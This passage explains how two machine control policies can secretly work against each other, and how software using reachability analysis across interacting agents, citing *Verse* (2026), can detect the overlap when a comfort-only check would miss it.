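Someone who read both lines together would easily see the overlap, but a supplier who inspected only one would not. A program can also find it if it has both policies and a rule that the two machines must never run at the same time. *Verse* (2026) describes software that applies reachability analysis to several interacting agents at once. A check on comfort alone would miss the overlap, because the room stays at a pleasant temperature while the machines work against each other.
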